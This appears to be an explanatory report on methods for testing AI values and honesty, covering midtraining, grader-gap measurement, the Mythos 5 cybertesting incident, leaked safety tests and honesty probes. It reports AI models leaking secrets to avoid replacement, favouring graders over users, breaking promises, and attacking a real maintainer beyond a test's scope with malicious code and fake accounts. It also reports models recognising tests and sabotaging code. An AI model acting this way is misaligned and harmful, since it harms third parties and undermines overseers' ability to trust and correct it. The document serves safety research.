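Example conversations can fit several values equally well, so a tester may not be able to tell from them which value a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained preferences for certain cheeses by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

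The researchers used the same method against misconduct by agents. In their test, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets. They trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%.

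The test setting was unfamiliar to the models, but the temptation in it was self-preservation, which the researchers had written the principles to address. The figures therefore show that the models applied in their actions what they had learned from reading and conversation, but not how they would handle a temptation that the principles don't cover.

Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more detailed ones. Starting from five rules, they wrote one version that explained the values behind each rule and another, equally long, that added more detailed rules. Both versions reduced misconduct compared with the five rules alone, but they differed on one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In the other, it fell from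 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules. Explanations seem to have an advantage, though a smaller one than a comparison with the five rules alone would suggest.

### Pleasing a grader or serving users

A model can also behave well to please its grader. It behaves just like an honest model as long as the grader rewards honesty, so only a conflict test can tell them apart. In a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built such a test by changing what a model believes about its grader, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

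1. Pick two ways of writing code that are equally good, such as two styles of loop.
2. Write thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers the first style and users prefer the second. Fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

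The result is the grader gap:

gap = rate of the first style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

A model that serves users has a negative gap, and one that serves the grader has a positive gap. The swap matters because a model that learns only that its grader likes a style may conclude that users like it too. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI behaves, to keep models from copying the behavior.

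The researchers applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among the other parties changed much less.

The next experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, as reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

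| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had gone along with the grader in both conditions, so someone who saw only the 9% would wrongly think that it had learned to keep its word. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave the same pattern.

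To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible but also favours their method. Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provide better evidence for the method. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

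The rise during training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents. A large gap doesn't explain why a model follows its grader. It could be seeking approval for its own sake or to avoid retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

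### What Mythos 5 called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked real people. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. It had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

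AISI published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes how the researchers replayed the attack with simulated tools. In long tasks, a program periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They gave the model each edited summary, then either let it continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

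After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

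The direct question may explain part of the difference, because it draws attention to harm and the task does not. In the runs where they attacked, models considered possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of that training to check.

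An interview is therefore a poor way for the company to check whether its model is honest. The model might correctly explain why hiding a failed test is dishonest, then hide one halfway through a long job.

### When safety tests leak

Safety scenarios can end up in training data like any other published test, so the company should also check whether its model was trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

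A mathematics problem that leaks into the training data normally raises the score, but a leaked safety scenario could raise or lower it. A model that has read about the blackmail test may learn that the right response is to refuse. It may also learn from the published transcripts that an AI in that position resorts to blackmail. Such reading can have a large effect. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail.

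Methods for detecting contamination in ordinary benchmarks can show whether a model recites a scenario, but not how reading it changed the model's behavior. New scenarios are safer to test with, and they still reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

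Even a new scenario fails to reveal a model's values if the model recognises it as a test. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead of training the models to believe it. One model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another called the stated preference a trap. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training, though they warn that future models may notice such changes too.

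In the AISI replay, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. The replay can't show whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

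Testers also can't correct for test recognition by assuming that it always makes models look better. Models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally held back from misconduct, but Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated. In the original incident, the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

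The obvious answer is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably tell from real deployment. A newer model often recognised the replay, which suggests that tests have to become more realistic with each generation of models.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps but misses some cases. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two copies of o3 mentioned their grader in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. They also report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading.

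### Reading honesty from a model's activity

To look for what a model doesn't write down, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers h for every token. A linear probe for honesty computes

P(honest) = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by a weight, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Only w and b are trained, on examples that people have labelled honest or dishonest.

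An accurate probe may itself have memorized its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test with random labels. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing the one for each word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

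| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the large one could memorize nearly everything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

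The company could apply this to honesty by collecting 1,000 statements, half of them lies, and writing ten paraphrases of each. Suppose it splits the paraphrases at random, so that the same statement appears in both the training and test sets, and a probe classifies 94% of the test paraphrases correctly. The company then gives each statement a random label, shared by all its paraphrases, and trains the probe again. If the probe now scores 88%, its selectivity is only 6 points, and it may mostly be recognising individual statements. This control works like shuffling diagnoses by person. Keeping all paraphrases of a statement in the same set should likewise bring accuracy on the random labels down to about 50%.

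Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, would help it answer directly. States from later positions in the reasoning helped less often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

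*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what the control measures. Its method, which uses prompts in place of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that results on random labels carry no information about the representation. A model's activity identifies words, so a probe that uses this information well will do well on the control even with little capacity of its own.

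For honesty, shortcuts are a bigger problem than memorization. High selectivity doesn't rule out a shortcut, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, goes too far in taking it as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property. If the company produced all its lies by instructing the model to lie, a probe could learn to detect the instruction. The probe would still look highly selective, because random labels have nothing to do with the instruction and it would fail the control task. But it would miss a lie that the model told without being asked. The company needs conflict cases here too, such as unprompted lies and true statements made after an instruction to lie.

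Even a probe that passes these tests doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers have to change the model's activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which pushing the model's activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The company could do the same with the direction its honesty probe found, and check whether the model then lies more or less often.
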